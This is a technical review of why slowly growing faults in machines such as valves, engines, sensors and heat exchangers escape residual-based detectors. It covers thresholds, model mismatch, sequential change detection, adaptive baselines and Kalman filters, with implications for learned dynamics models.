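# Slow faults that look like ordinary model error: why they are hard to detect, and what they imply for learned dynamics models

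## Slow faults, residuals and the band of normal error

Fault detection is the part of control engineering concerned with noticing when a machine has begun to go wrong. A common method for engines, aircraft and chemical plants is to use a model to calculate what a healthy machine would be doing and compare the result with sensor readings. A large gap points to a fault. This works well for parts that break suddenly, but less well for faults that grow over weeks or years, such as a valve that wears, a sensor whose zero point drifts or a heat exchanger that collects deposits. No model predicts a real machine exactly, and for much of the time a slow fault is present, the gap it produces is no larger than the model's ordinary error.

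*Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, the standard vocabulary of the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), defines a fault as an unpermitted deviation of some property of a system from its acceptable condition, and a failure as a permanent interruption of the system's ability to do its job. A machine can therefore have a fault for years without failing, and detection is useful during that time.

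### One valve, from model to alarm

A control valve in a sugar factory in Lublin, Poland, is a convenient example because many research groups have tested fault detectors on a simulation of it, the DAMADICS benchmark. The valve sets the flow of thin juice into the first stage of an evaporator, as de Almeida and Park describe in *Fault Detection and Diagnosis in the DAMADICS Benchmark Actuator System*. Too little juice can overheat the chamber, with a risk of explosion. A controller sends a position command, a pneumatic motor moves a rod, and the rod opens or closes the valve. Sensors measure the rod's position, the flow, the juice temperature and the pressure on either side of the valve.

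A model of the healthy valve takes the command, the pressures and the temperature and returns a predicted flow. Its core can be a single line:

F̂ = K(x) · √(P₁ − P₂)

Here x is the valve opening, K(x) expresses how easily juice passes at that opening, and P₁ and P₂ are the pressures before and after the valve. The model serves as the reference for healthy behaviour. The residual is the measured flow minus the predicted flow, r = F − F̂.

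Even on a healthy valve the residual is never exactly zero, so someone has to choose how large it may get before an alarm sounds. That threshold sets the normal band, the range of residual values that count as fault-free. *A fault diagnosis benchmark of technical systems with incomplete data* (Jung, Frisk and colleagues, 2025) compares six detection systems on a four-cylinder Volvo engine. One of them, by Anna Sztyber-Betley, takes a common approach. It trains small neural networks on fault-free driving to predict one engine signal from others. It then sets the band at the average healthy residual plus or minus two standard deviations, calculated separately for different ranges of the measured quantity.

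If the healthy residual follows a bell curve, about 4.6% of healthy readings fall outside a band of two standard deviations either side of the mean. At one reading a second, that is about 160 false alarms an hour. Sztyber-Betley's system therefore averages the band crossings, with a memory of roughly 25 seconds, before a classifier decides whether there is a fault. In one count of its results, it flagged 213 of 16,800 healthy readings (a false alarm rate of 1.3%) and missed 21,573 of 127,513 faulty ones (a missed detection rate of 17%). Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and *A Novel Fault Detection Approach combining Adaptive Thresholding and Fuzzy Reasoning* (2012) describes this compromise as the main difficulty of the method.

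For a fault that grows, a third measure, the detection delay, matters more. This is the time from the start of the fault to the first alarm it causes, and until that alarm the fault counts as a missed detection. De Almeida and Park trained statistical models of the valve's signals, one for normal running and one for each of three abrupt faults. The system caught the abrupt faults at once. When they let a pressure fault grow gradually, the first sign came at 5.6% of full strength, and the system identified the fault correctly only at 27.8%.

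### Noise and model mismatch

The normal band contains two kinds of error, which behave very differently as more data arrive. The first is noise, which is random. If the flow meter scatters by 1% around the true flow, the average of 10,000 independent readings scatters by only 0.01%, because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of readings. At one reading a second, collecting them takes less than three hours.

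Model mismatch is the model's systematic error on a healthy system. Suppose the engineers fitted K(x) with cool juice, and the model predicts 0.5% too little flow whenever the juice is warmer. Averaging 10,000 readings on a warm day estimates that 0.5% error very precisely but doesn't remove it. A worn valve that passes 0.5% too much juice would produce the same average residual, so on a warm day the engineers can't distinguish wear from the effect of temperature using this average alone.

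The engine study shows the same thing in a real model, which fits visibly worse when the driving is dynamic, so the mismatch comes and goes with the driving. *Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis Capabilities for Wind Turbine Hydraulic Pitch Systems* (2023) explains how such mismatch arises in the hydraulics that adjust the angle of a turbine's blades. Designers can construct a residual so that outside disturbances cancel out, but if the parameters are slightly wrong, the disturbances still affect it.

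Model mismatch can also change slowly without a fault. *Environmental Variation or Instrumental Drift?* (2024) compares low-cost carbon dioxide sensors with a reference instrument and finds that the measurement error depends on temperature. This relationship is stable over short periods but drifts over longer ones. A residual that grows through the autumn might therefore come from the season, an ageing sensor or both.

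To keep false alarms rare, the band has to cover everything a healthy plant does. In *OperAItor* (2026), normal operation of a simulated chemical plant includes measurement noise and temporary steps of 3 K in cooling-water temperature and 10% in steam pressure. Such disturbances also widen the band unless the model accounts for them. Averaging can reduce the part of the band due to noise, but the part due to model mismatch remains until someone improves the model.

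### Wear, creeping sensors and fouling

**Actuator wear.** An actuator is the part that turns a command into motion or force. Wear makes it deliver less than the command asks for, or deliver it late. On a test rig for linear actuators, Ruiz Carcel and Starr (2018), in *Data set for "Data-based Detection and Diagnosis of Faults in Linear Actuators"*, introduced lost lubrication, spalling (flaking of the metal surface) and backlash (free play between moving parts) in gradual steps. *Exponential Auto-Tuning Fault-Tolerant Control of N Degrees-of-Freedom Manipulators Subject to Torque Constraints* (2023) puts lost effectiveness into a formula for robot joints:

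ε(t) = 1 − e^(−γt)

Here ε is the share of performance lost and γ the rate at which the fault evolves. With γ at 0.001 per day, the joint loses 3% of its performance in a month and 31% in a year. Wear in service usually takes months or years, whereas the slowest DAMADICS faults develop fully in 86,000 simulated seconds, about a day. Lost effectiveness produces a residual that scales with the command and disappears when the actuator is at rest. Backlash produces a residual mainly when the motion reverses.

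In **sensor bias creep**, the machine works normally but its sensor becomes less accurate. Ohmura, Thürlimann and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Long-term Wear and Tear of Ion-Selective pH Sensors*, kept pH sensors in treated urine for up to 731 days and tested them 47 times in solutions of known pH. The output of such a sensor changes by about 59 millivolts per pH unit and should be zero at pH 7. After a year, the zero point had moved by as much as 25 millivolts in one commercial type and by about 75 in two others, so a liquid at pH 7 would read as 7.4 or 8.3. The sensitivity hardly changed. For the two worse types, the drift rate comes to about 0.0035 pH units a day.

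Creep can be much faster than that. Gyroscope makers typically specify how far the bias may drift in about 100 seconds, according to *Stochastic High Fidelity Autonomous Fixed Wing Aircraft Flight Simulator* (2023). *Who Let the Diamonds Out?* (2025) reports a slower case, in which magnetometers drifted for over six months, and links the drift to ageing components, particularly a light detector. Whatever its speed, a creeping bias adds the same amount to the residual at every operating point.

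**Fouling** is the build-up of deposits on a surface, which changes a physical parameter of the process. In a heated tank, the heater delivers heat at the rate Q = U · A · ΔT, where U is the heat transfer coefficient, A is the area of the heating surface and ΔT is the temperature difference across it. Fouling lowers U, commonly over weeks or months, though this depends heavily on the fluid. *Fast Bayesian equipment condition monitoring via simulation based inference* (2026) models fouling as a series of small random increments after an onset time, each of which further reduces the exchanger's overall conductance. If U has fallen by a tenth, the residual in delivered heat is a tenth of what the healthy heater would have supplied, so it is largest at full load and zero when the heater is off.

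Industrial operators can rarely measure U directly, so they infer it from temperatures, flows and pressures. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) points out that controllers compensate for fouling and so hold these same quantities steady. The measurements therefore show less of the fault, an effect called absorption below.

Isermann (2004), in *Model-Based Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, distinguishes additive faults from multiplicative ones. An additive fault, such as a sensor offset, shifts a signal by an amount that doesn't depend on what the machine is doing. A multiplicative fault is a change in a parameter of the process, such as a lower U. Its effect depends on the signal it multiplies, so it can be invisible while the machine runs gently.

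### Slow is not the same as small

Isermann also sorts faults by how they develop over time. An abrupt fault is a sudden step, an incipient fault drifts, and an intermittent fault comes and goes. A fault's size is separate from its timing, and Isermann says detectors should catch "small faults with abrupt or incipient time behaviour". The smallest sensor faults in the engine study are small but abrupt, since the reading is suddenly 5% off and stays there. The pH sensors went wrong slowly, over a year, and by then some were off by more than a full pH unit.

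The valve benchmark deliberately separates abrupt faults, which come in three sizes, from gradual ones. In *Faults diagnosis using self-organizing maps*, Katunin, Amarowicz and Chrzanowski first compared each simulated signal's extremes, mean and variance with healthy values. These simple checks missed 4 of 10 small abrupt faults, 2 of 14 large abrupt faults and 7 of 10 gradual ones. The totals are only roughly comparable because the groups contain different faults, and one sensor fault left the signals identical to healthy ones, so no method could have found it. Five faults appear in both large abrupt and gradual forms. The checks caught all five in the abrupt form but only three in the gradual form, missing sedimentation in the valve and a fault in the motor's spring. The sample is small, but it suggests that the speed at which a fault develops affects detection independently of the kind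 of fault.

The fault-diagnosis literature separates slow faults from small ones less cleanly. Its usual word for a slow fault is "incipient", which Demetriou and Polycarpou (1998), in *Incipient fault diagnosis of dynamical systems using online approximators*, explain as slowly developing, with worn equipment in mind. But Bartys, Calado and colleagues (2002), in *Fault diagnosis of industrial actuators in a sugar factory*, wrote of "small (incipient, hard to detect) faults". Surveys differ in the same way. *A review of data driven-based incipient fault diagnosis* (2016) defines incipient faults by their low amplitude, which disturbance and noise easily mask. Safaeipour, Forouzanfar and Casavola (2021), in *A survey and classification of incipient fault diagnosis approaches*, start from gradual growth at a low rate and add that such faults usually go unnoticed in their early stages. Power-network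 engineers use the word in another sense. *Incipient Fault Detection in Power Distribution System* (2023) applies it to disturbances that clear themselves within four cycles of the current, a small fraction of a second.

If "incipient" means small enough for noise to cover, then incipient faults are hard to detect by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. If a fault is instead defined by its growth, experiments can test whether it is hard to detect. In what follows, a slow fault is one that starts near zero and grows gradually, however large it ends up. Slowness is relative to the machine. *Learning-Oriented Fault-Tolerant Control for UAVs with Time-Varying Fault Estimation* (2026) assumes, for drones, that the fault evolves slowly compared with the system's own dynamics and changes by no more than a fixed amount from one sample to the next. Setting that amount to zero gives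 the constant fault that most estimation methods assume, an assumption that suits abrupt failures better than gradual decay.

### Models learned from data

The engine models above were neural networks that had learned healthy behaviour from recordings. A learned dynamics model extends the idea to a whole system. It is fitted to data and predicts the next state from the current state and the action taken. Roboticists often call it a world model and use it for planning. Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, trained such models on four simulated walking and running robots and used the squared prediction error, a kind of residual, as a warning signal. The predictions can become less accurate when something the model does not observe changes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ε-WM*, write a robot's next state as a function of its state, its action and unobserved physical parameters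 such as payload, friction and motor strength. Their method is for sudden changes in those parameters, as when an arm picks up an unknown load. But friction also rises with wear and motors weaken with age, so the data gradually move away from what the model learned. This is gradual distribution shift, and to anyone watching the prediction error it poses the same problem as a slow fault in a valve. We therefore need to ask why slow faults escape detectors that watch a residual, and what the reasons predict for learned dynamics models when the real system drifts away from them.

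## Theory: how long a growing fault stays inside the band

Suppose engineers fit a model to a healthy machine and keep it fixed as the reference. A fault then starts at zero and grows at a constant drift rate. The time until the alarm depends on that rate, the noise and the model mismatch. The next section covers a further problem that arises when the reference updates as data arrive.

### The smallest fault a threshold must reveal

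If we ignore noise for now, the residual on a healthy machine equals the mismatch m, and the engineers know only that m lies between −M and +M. To avoid false alarms, they have to set the threshold at M or higher. A fault of size f changes the residual to m + f. With the threshold at M, the alarm sounds when m + f leaves the band from −M to +M.

If m is +M, any positive fault sets off the alarm. If m is −M, the fault must first cancel the existing error, which takes M, and then raise the residual to the threshold at +M, which takes another M. So an alarm is certain only once the fault exceeds 2M. If the model of the sugar-factory valve can be wrong by 0.5% of the flow in either direction, the error caused by wear must exceed 1% of the flow before an alarm is certain.

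*Plug-and-play fault diagnosis and control-reconfiguration* (2014) derives a condition of this form for networks of connected subsystems. Each monitor adds up the worst case of every uncertainty to get a threshold ε̄ that no healthy subsystem can cross. Detection at time t is then certain if

|Σ λ^(t−1−h) · φ(h)| > 2ε̄(t)

where φ(h) is the effect of the fault at step h, the sum runs from the start of the fault, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the past the filter retains. A λ close to 1 means a long memory, but this doesn't lower the limit. Under a constant fault the left side approaches φ/(1−λ). A constant uncertainty of w̄ per step builds the threshold up to w̄/(1−λ) in the same way, so the memory cancels and the condition reduces to φ > 2w̄. Working the machine harder may not help either, because the threshold grows with the control input. It helps only if the fault's effect grows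 faster.

The factor of two also holds for a learned model. In *Fault Detection and Isolation of Uncertain Nonlinear Parabolic PDE Systems*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2022) train a neural network on the unknown dynamics of a simulated transport-reaction process and then freeze its weights. If ξ* is the network's largest error and ϱ a small safety margin, the fault's effect must exceed 2ξ* + 2ϱ. It must also stay above that limit for a minimum time, which gets longer as the effect gets closer to the limit. They argue that enough neurons can make ξ* arbitrarily small, so that even small faults become detectable. But their theorem guarantees this accuracy only along trajectories like those in training, and they propose to measure ξ* during training too. If the process moves into conditions the network has not seen, the bound may no longer hold.

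Other published conditions have a factor of one. Varga (2019), in *Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, computes the smallest detectable fault as the one whose contribution to the residual equals the largest possible contribution from noise. *Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis Capabilities for Wind Turbine Hydraulic Pitch Systems* requires the fault's effect to exceed the combined effect of parameter errors and disturbances. The study allows parameter errors of ±80% in the friction coefficients and ±40% in the oil's stiffness.

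A fault just above such a limit is bigger than any healthy error, but an error of the opposite sign can still keep the residual inside the band. If the mismatch is equally likely to be anywhere between −M and +M, a fault of size f causes an alarm with probability f/(2M). This probability is one half for a fault of size M and reaches one at 2M.

### Drift against noise alone

Now assume a perfect model and white noise (independent from one sample to the next) with standard deviation σ. The fault grows by 0.001σ per sample, and the alarm sounds as soon as one residual falls outside ±4σ. Without noise, that would happen at sample 4,000.

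Noise makes the alarm come sooner. At sample 1,000 the fault has reached 1σ, so an upward noise excursion of 3σ is enough to trigger the alarm, and each sample has a 0.13% chance of producing one. Adding up these chances from the start of the fault gives a median delay of about 1,170 samples, when the fault is only 1.2σ and well inside the band. About 95% of alarms come before sample 1,630. The same threshold also gives a false alarm on a healthy machine about once every 15,800 samples.

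A detector with memory can do much better. It multiplies each residual by the size the fault would have had at that moment, so that later samples count for more, and adds up the results. Cao, Xie and Gebraeel (2015), in *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection*, describe this as matching the data against a triangle. With r for the drift rate, the statistic's expected value after n samples, divided by its standard deviation, is

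signal-to-noise ratio = (r/σ) · √(n³/3)

The n³/3 approximates the sum 1² + 2² + … + n². Setting the ratio to 5 gives n³ = 3 · 25 · σ²/r², or 75 million, so n is about 422. By then the fault has reached only 0.42σ, which is too small to notice in a plot of the raw residual.

Cao and colleagues' general formula for the delay gives the same figure. For a single sensor, the delay is (6bσ²/r²)^(1/3), where b is the alarm threshold on the log-likelihood ratio, a measure of how much better a ramp explains the data than no fault does. A ratio of 5 corresponds to b = 12.5. They also prove that, if the detector assumes a slope in advance, false alarms are on average at least e^b samples apart, here at least 268,000. To make false alarms that rare, the single-sample threshold would have to rise to about 4.63σ, and its typical delay would rise to 1,800 samples, more than four times the delay of the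 detector with memory.

### Sequential tests for gradual change

Statisticians study this problem as quickest change detection, where the goal is to raise an alarm as soon as possible after a change while limiting false alarms. The classical theory deals with step changes. Its best-known test, CUSUM (cumulative sum), keeps a running total of the evidence for a change and resets it to zero whenever it turns negative. The survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) gives an example in which the total stays near zero before the change, then climbs and sets off the alarm 60 samples after the change. That delay is two months at one sample a day, or one second at 60 samples a second.

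Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, extend the theory to changes that keep developing. They write g(n) for the evidence a detector can expect to collect in the first n samples after the change, and α for the permitted false alarm rate. When α is small, no test can have a worst-case average delay much below the n at which g(n) reaches |ln α|. A CUSUM computed over a limited window of recent samples achieves this bound.

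For a step, the evidence grows in proportion to n, so the delay grows in proportion to |ln α|. For a ramp, the evidence is r²n³/6σ², so the delay grows only with the cube root of |ln α|. Making false alarms a million times rarer would lengthen the delay in the ramp example from 422 samples to about 540, whereas the delay for a step would roughly double. The delay increases even less for a fault that grows exponentially, which is the paper's worked example. Gradual faults take a long time to detect, but each new sample adds more evidence than the last. The result doesn't cover changes whose visible effect dies away too quickly, and an updating reference can make a fault's visible effect do that.

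The cube root also means that halving the drift rate multiplies the delay by 2^(2/3), or about 1.6, rather than by 2. In simulations by Cao and colleagues with ten of 100 sensors drifting, a ninefold increase in the drift rate cut the average delay from 54.15 samples to 12.74. That is a factor of 4.25, close to the 4.33 that the formula predicts.

They also found that tests designed for steps are nearly as fast on ramps. In the example, the best plain average covers the most recent two thirds of the time since the fault began, and it reaches a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 after 439 samples, compared with 422 for a test matched to the ramp. However, step tests misestimate when the fault began. Differencing, or subtracting each reading from the next, is a mistake because it turns the ramp into a constant shift that is tiny relative to the noise (0.001σ against 1.4σ in the example). On simulated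 aircraft engine data, differencing made a plainly visible trend almost disappear.

These results assume that the detector knows exactly how healthy data behave. *Robust Quickest Change Detection in Non-Stationary Processes* (2023) allows the behaviour after the change to vary over time and to be imprecisely known, but mismatch is uncertainty about the behaviour before the change. *Robust Score-Based Quickest Change Detection* (2024) shows that this is more damaging because a cumulative statistic has to drift downwards on healthy data. If it drifts upwards, only a very large threshold can keep false alarms rare.

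In its simplest form, CUSUM subtracts a fixed allowance from every residual before adding it to the total. If the mismatch exceeds the allowance, the total climbs on a healthy machine and eventually crosses any threshold. The allowance must therefore be at least M. But if the mismatch is −M, the total starts to climb only after the fault has passed 2M, so the factor of two applies to CUSUM as well.

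### Mismatch that averaging leaves in place

In the same example, the model may also have a constant mismatch of unknown size, up to 2σ in either direction. An average over a few hundred samples removes nearly all the noise, so it is close to the mismatch plus the fault. The band for this average has to be at least ±2σ wide to cover every healthy machine. The average then leaves the band at about sample 2,000 if the model is exactly right, and at about sample 4,000 if the mismatch is −2σ. Averaging over more samples doesn't make either crossing earlier, and it adds some lag.

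A threshold on single residuals must now be about 6σ, with 2σ for mismatch and 4σ for noise. In the worst case, it typically raises an alarm after about 5,200 samples. Memory therefore cuts the worst-case delay by about a fifth when mismatch is present, compared with more than three quarters for noise alone at an equal false alarm rate.

If the engineers know that the mismatch is constant, they can still detect the fault by ignoring the level of the residual and watching its slope. When they fit a straight line with an unknown starting level, the slope reaches a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 at n³ = 12 · 25 · σ²/r², which is 669 samples here. A strictly constant mismatch is therefore only a minor obstacle to detection.

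Real mismatch rarely stays constant, though. Suppose the engineers know only that it stays within ±2σ, and compare two valves. One has a constant mismatch of −2σ and is wearing at 0.001σ per sample. The other is healthy, but its mismatch rises from −2σ to +2σ at the same rate because the juice is slowly changing temperature. For 4,000 samples the two valves produce statistically identical residuals, so no test that uses only the residual can distinguish them, however much data it keeps.

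*Guaranteed Fault Detection and Isolation for Switched Affine Models* (2017) uses computation to find how long a window of data must be before the same record could not have come from both a healthy system and a faulty one, given the errors permitted for each. An index measures the separation between the two as the window lengthens. In some cases the index levels off before they become distinguishable, and the paper takes this as a sign to stop looking for a longer window. The remaining option is to reduce the uncertainty, for instance with more precise sensors.

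Sometimes a fault stays hidden because of how the machine is operated. *Guaranteed Model-Based Fault Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) gives the example of a faulty valve that never receives a command to close, so its fault cannot be distinguished from healthy operation over any finite window. The paper notes that examples of such faults are not hard to find in real applications.

Signal-processing engineers call a similar limit the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) wall. A radio receiver can detect a weak transmission by checking whether the total power is higher than noise alone would produce, but this works only if the noise power is known. *BCI-Walls* (2022) applies the idea to brain recordings. If the noise power is known only to within a factor ρ either way, the number of samples needed becomes infinite when the SNR falls to ρ − 1/ρ. With an uncertainty of 10% (ρ = 1.1), a signal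 weaker than about 19% of the noise power can't be detected this way, however long the recording.

Bollig, Disch and colleagues (2016) prove in *SNR-Walls in Eigenvalue-based Spectrum Sensing* that a wall can also arise when the uncertainty is about how the noise is correlated, over time or between receivers, rather than about its power. These detectors look for extra power or correlation, not a shift in the average, so the formulas don't apply to a drifting residual, but the reason for the wall still applies.

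### Mismatch that wanders

It is pessimistic to assume that the mismatch can do anything within fixed limits. A random walk is often more realistic. At each sample, the mismatch takes a small random step of standard deviation s, with no tendency to return. After n samples it has typically moved by s√n, while the fault has moved by rn. The fault eventually exceeds the typical mismatch because it always moves in the same direction, but this can take a very long time.

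If noise is negligible, the signal-to-noise ratio after n samples is r√n/s, and it reaches 5 when

n = 25 · s²/r²

Let s be 0.01σ, which looks harmless beside the noise because the typical movement reaches 1σ only after 10,000 samples. In the running example, the formula gives 2,500 samples, or about 2,600 after allowing for the noise, compared with 422 without the wandering.

A random walk also makes the detection delay much more sensitive to drift rate. A fault that grows ten times more slowly takes 100 times as long to detect against a random walk, compared with 4.6 times as long against noise alone. The table gives delays in samples for three drift rates. The statistics with memory must reach a signal-to-noise ratio of 5, and the wandering mismatch has s = 0.01σ.

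| Drift per sample | Single residual outside ±4σ, noise only (typical) | With memory, noise only | With memory, noise and wandering mismatch | Mismatch anywhere within ±2σ (earliest certain detection) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01σ | 190 | 91 | 100 | 400 |
| 0.001σ | 1,170 | 422 | 2,600 | 4,000 |
| 0.0001σ | 5,500 | 1,960 | 250,000 | 40,000 |

The size of the fault at detection is perhaps more informative. Against noise alone, slower faults are caught while they are smaller, at 0.9σ for the fastest rate in the table and 0.2σ for the slowest. Against a wandering mismatch, slower faults grow larger before they are caught, reaching 1σ at the fastest rate and 25σ at the slowest. This is the clearest theoretical reason to treat slowness itself as an obstacle, separate from small size. Slowness becomes an obstacle when the healthy model error moves on the same timescale as the fault. Noise alone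 doesn't create this problem, because a detector can average it away over a long enough time.

A pure random walk has no bounds, so at the slowest drift rate it does more harm than the mismatch confined to ±2σ. It also limits how long a frozen model stays usable. With s at 0.01σ, the mismatch leaves a ±4σ band after 160,000 samples on average, even without a fault. Engineers then have a good reason to refit the model, but refitting risks fitting the fault as well.

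### Rare faults and the price of a lower threshold

Lowering the threshold would shorten all these delays but raise the false alarm rate. Most machines are healthy most of the time, so even a low rate would produce many false alarms because there are so many checks.

Suppose a maintenance team makes 10,000 checks, ten of them on machines with a fault that shifts the test statistic by three standard deviations. If the statistic follows a bell curve and we count only upward crossings, the results are as follows.

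| Threshold, in standard deviations | False alarms | Faults caught, out of 10 | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 83% |
| 3 | 13 | 5.0 | 27% |
| 2 | 227 | 8.4 | 3.6% |

Going from 3 to 2 catches 3.4 more faults and adds 214 false alarms, or about 63 for each extra fault caught. Someone has to investigate every alarm, and a team that finds nothing 27 times out of 28 will probably stop looking carefully.

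For a slow fault, lowering the threshold helps less than the table suggests, because a fault missed today will be larger next month. The benefit is an earlier alarm, and in the running example each 1σ reduction in the single-sample threshold triggers it about 1,000 samples sooner.

If noise is the only source of error, the team can make false alarms rare with little extra delay. At one sample a second, the guaranteed 268,000 samples between false alarms is only 3.1 days. On a machine that develops a fault once in five years, that could mean almost 600 false alarms for every real one. Raising the threshold until false alarms are at least 50 years apart increases the delay for a ramp only from 422 samples to about 503, because that delay depends only weakly on the false alarm rate. A single-sample threshold would have to rise to about 6.2σ to achieve the same rate, and its typical delay would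 be about 3,350 samples.

This isn't possible with mismatch. If warm juice pushes the residual out of the band, it will do so on every warm day, for hours at a time. Waiting for several alarms in a row filters out chance crossings, but it won't filter out these alarms. Without a better model, the team can only widen the band until it covers the mismatch. Each extra σ of width adds 1,000 samples to the delay at a drift of 0.001σ per sample, and 10,000 at 0.0001σ per sample.

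## Theory: how adapting models and feedback control hide a fault

When engineers let the reference follow the data, it can also follow a slow fault, which keeps the residual small while the fault grows. This is absorption, and it can happen even when nobody intends to update the reference. A Kalman filter can absorb a fault into its state estimate, a model can follow a drifting sensor among its inputs, and a controller can cancel a fault's effect on the measured output.

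### Updating the baseline

The simplest updating reference is a running average. Let e be the residual of the original model and b the baseline, meaning the current estimate of that residual's healthy level. After each sample, the baseline moves a fraction α of the way towards the new residual:

b_new = b + α · (e − b)

The alarm now depends on the adjusted residual, e − b. The gain α also determines the baseline's memory, which is roughly 1/α samples.

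Suppose a fault raises e by r per sample. The baseline lags behind at first, but a wider gap produces larger updates. Once α(e − b) equals r, the baseline rises as fast as the fault and the gap stops growing. The adjusted residual therefore settles at

e − b = r/α

In the running example, where r is 0.001σ, a gain of 0.01 gives an average adjusted residual of 0.1σ. The average gets within 5% of that value after about 300 samples and stays there. After 100,000 samples the fault has reached 100σ, but the adjusted residual crosses a ±4σ alarm threshold only about 9% more often than it does on a healthy machine.

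A fault has to grow faster than αT per sample to bring the average adjusted residual up to a threshold T. With T at 4σ, this critical drift rate is 0.04σ per sample, 40 times the rate in the example. If a fault grows more slowly, the average stays below the threshold however large the fault becomes, and only chance noise can set off the alarm. Equivalently, the average stays below the threshold if the fault takes longer to grow to T (T/r, here 4,000 samples) than the baseline's time constant (1/α, here 100 samples). A low drift rate can therefore prevent the alarm altogether when the reference updates, whereas it only delays the alarm when the reference is frozen.

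Adding up the adjusted residuals helps if the engineers know exactly how healthy data behave. A constant offset of 0.1σ then becomes detectable after roughly 2,600 samples, the same delay as for the wandering mismatch in the previous section. The delays match because a gain of 0.01 is best for tracking a mismatch that wanders by 0.01σ per sample. But in a CUSUM test, any mismatch allowance above 0.1σ stops the total from climbing.

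The evidence of a fault remains in the baseline, because the adjusted residuals add up to the distance the baseline has moved, divided by α. Comparing today's baseline with the original one therefore reveals the fault. However, harmless ageing also moves the baseline, so this comparison brings back the ambiguity between ageing and faults that updating was meant to remove.

Some filters also estimate how fast the baseline is changing, using a second gain β. On a steady ramp, the estimated rate converges to r and the remaining lag disappears. With α at 0.01 and β at 0.000025, the adjusted residual in the example peaks at 0.07σ after 200 samples and then fades to zero. If a test treats the residuals as independent, its expected log-likelihood total is about 1 however long it runs, while an alarm in the previous section needed 12.5. Liang and colleagues' theory does not cover this case.

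### The cost of not updating

Tveten and Stakkeland (2024), in *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift*, measured both sides of this trade-off on data from 45 ship motors. Their model predicts the temperature of a motor's windings from power, speed, torque and cooling, and an unusually high residual suggests overheating. On several ships, maintenance work had changed the cooling and permanently shifted the residual, in one case lowering it by about 7 degrees. Tveten and Stakkeland compared a frozen reference with one adjusted by a running average. They injected 1,000 simulated overheating faults in each of three scenarios, including one in which they reversed the real shifts so that healthy motors appeared hotter.

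| Harmless shift in temperature | Reference | False alarms | Missed faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | Frozen | 189 | 58 |
| Upward | Updated | 4 | 95 |
| None | Frozen | 13 | 66 |
| None | Updated | 4 | 57 |
| Downward | Frozen | 4 | 68 |
| Downward | Updated | 4 | 30 |

After an upward shift, updating the reference removes nearly all the false alarms but misses 37 more faults than keeping it frozen. The frozen reference probably catches more because the shift has already pushed its residual part of the way to the threshold. After a downward shift, a fault has to cancel the shift first if the reference is frozen. Updating the reference then more than halves the missed faults and cuts the median delay from 82 minutes to 73.

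Tveten and Stakkeland leave the most recent samples out of the average so that it doesn't absorb a fault. This relies on their assumption that faults develop within hours, whereas harmless drifts last more than a day. Their simulated faults heat the windings by 0.62°C a minute. A cooling duct that clogs over several months would therefore count as a harmless drift, and the baseline would follow it. On a ramp that rises by r per sample, leaving out the last l samples adds only r·l to the adjusted residual. The shifts in this experiment were also sudden, so the experiment shows the value of updating after maintenance, but not how well updating separates gradual ageing from a gradual fault.

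### Errors absorbed into a Kalman filter's estimate

A Kalman filter estimates a changing state, such as an aircraft's position, from a model of its motion and noisy measurements. At each step it predicts the next measurement, subtracts the prediction from the actual reading to get the innovation, and adds a share of the innovation, called the gain, L, to its estimate. The gain has to be large enough for the estimate to follow real motion, but a slowly growing measurement error can look just like motion.

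*A Performance Analysis of a Tightly Coupled GPS/Inertial System* (Lee and O'Laughlin) describes this in aircraft navigation, where a filter combines satellite signals with inertial sensors (gyroscopes and accelerometers). The filter tends to treat a slow drift in a satellite signal as an error in its own position or velocity estimate, and corrects that estimate. In their simulations, drifts of 0.2 metres per second or less left the innovation (the difference between the measured and predicted signal) at around one or two standard deviations.

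Tanıl, Khanafseh and colleagues (2018), in *Sequential Integrity Monitoring for Kalman Filter Innovations-Based Detectors*, give the equations for any number of states and sensors. For one state that the filter expects to stay roughly constant, and one sensor that measures it directly, they reduce to

εₖ = (1 − L) · εₖ₋₁ + L · fₖ

νₖ = fₖ − εₖ₋₁

Here fₖ is the measurement fault at step k, εₖ is the average error it causes in the estimate, and νₖ is the average innovation. In the top equation, a share of the fault enters the estimate at every step. In the bottom one, the innovation contains only the part of the fault that the estimate has not yet absorbed. The equations are the same as for the running average, with L in place of α. When the fault is a ramp, the innovation settles at r/L while the error in the estimate grows by r per sample. If the filter also estimates velocity, the innovation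 falls to zero.

A fault can also enter through the prediction. Nam, Min and colleagues (2026) derive the corresponding equations for a faulty inertial sensor in *Kalman Filter Innovation-Based Optimal Integrity Monitoring Against Unknown Bias in Time Updates*. Suppose the one-state filter has a gain of 0.01 and healthy measurements, but each prediction falls short by 0.001σ. At every step, the average innovations match those from a measurement that creeps upwards by 0.001σ per sample, so the innovations alone can't show which fault is present. The faulty prediction leaves the estimate off by only about 0.1σ, because healthy measurements keep pulling it back, whereas a creeping measurement carries it away indefinitely.

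The state can even be the weights of a neural network. In *Staying Alive*, Hammond, Soderstrom and colleagues (2025) used a Kalman filter to update learned dynamics models as new measurements arrived. On a small test system with a drifting parameter, updating reduced the average prediction error from 0.12 to 0.0009, slightly below the validation error before the drift. So updating can be very effective when the system itself has changed. But when a sensor drifted in their refinery example, a catalytic cracking unit, the updated network learned to predict the faulty readings. In both cases the filter received the same kind of signal, a growing gap between prediction and measurement, so Hammond and colleagues recommend combining updates with fault detection and data checks.

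### Failure mode slope

For safety, engineers need to know how large an error a fault can cause before the detector has collected enough evidence to reveal it. The failure mode slope measures this as the error in the estimate divided by the detectable evidence. Tanıl and colleagues define the evidence, λ, by adding up the squared average innovations, each scaled by its variance. In the one-state filter with a small gain, that is approximately

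λ² = (ν₁² + ν₂² + … + νₙ²)/σ²

Doubling the fault doubles both the error and λ, so the slope depends only on how the fault develops over time. The worst-case fault profile is the pattern that gives the highest slope. In general it isn't a step, a ramp or a quadratic curve, and it has to cover the whole period since the fault began. Nam and colleagues trace the method to work by Joerger and Pervan in 2013 and note that the profile must be recomputed at every step, which takes more computation as time goes on.

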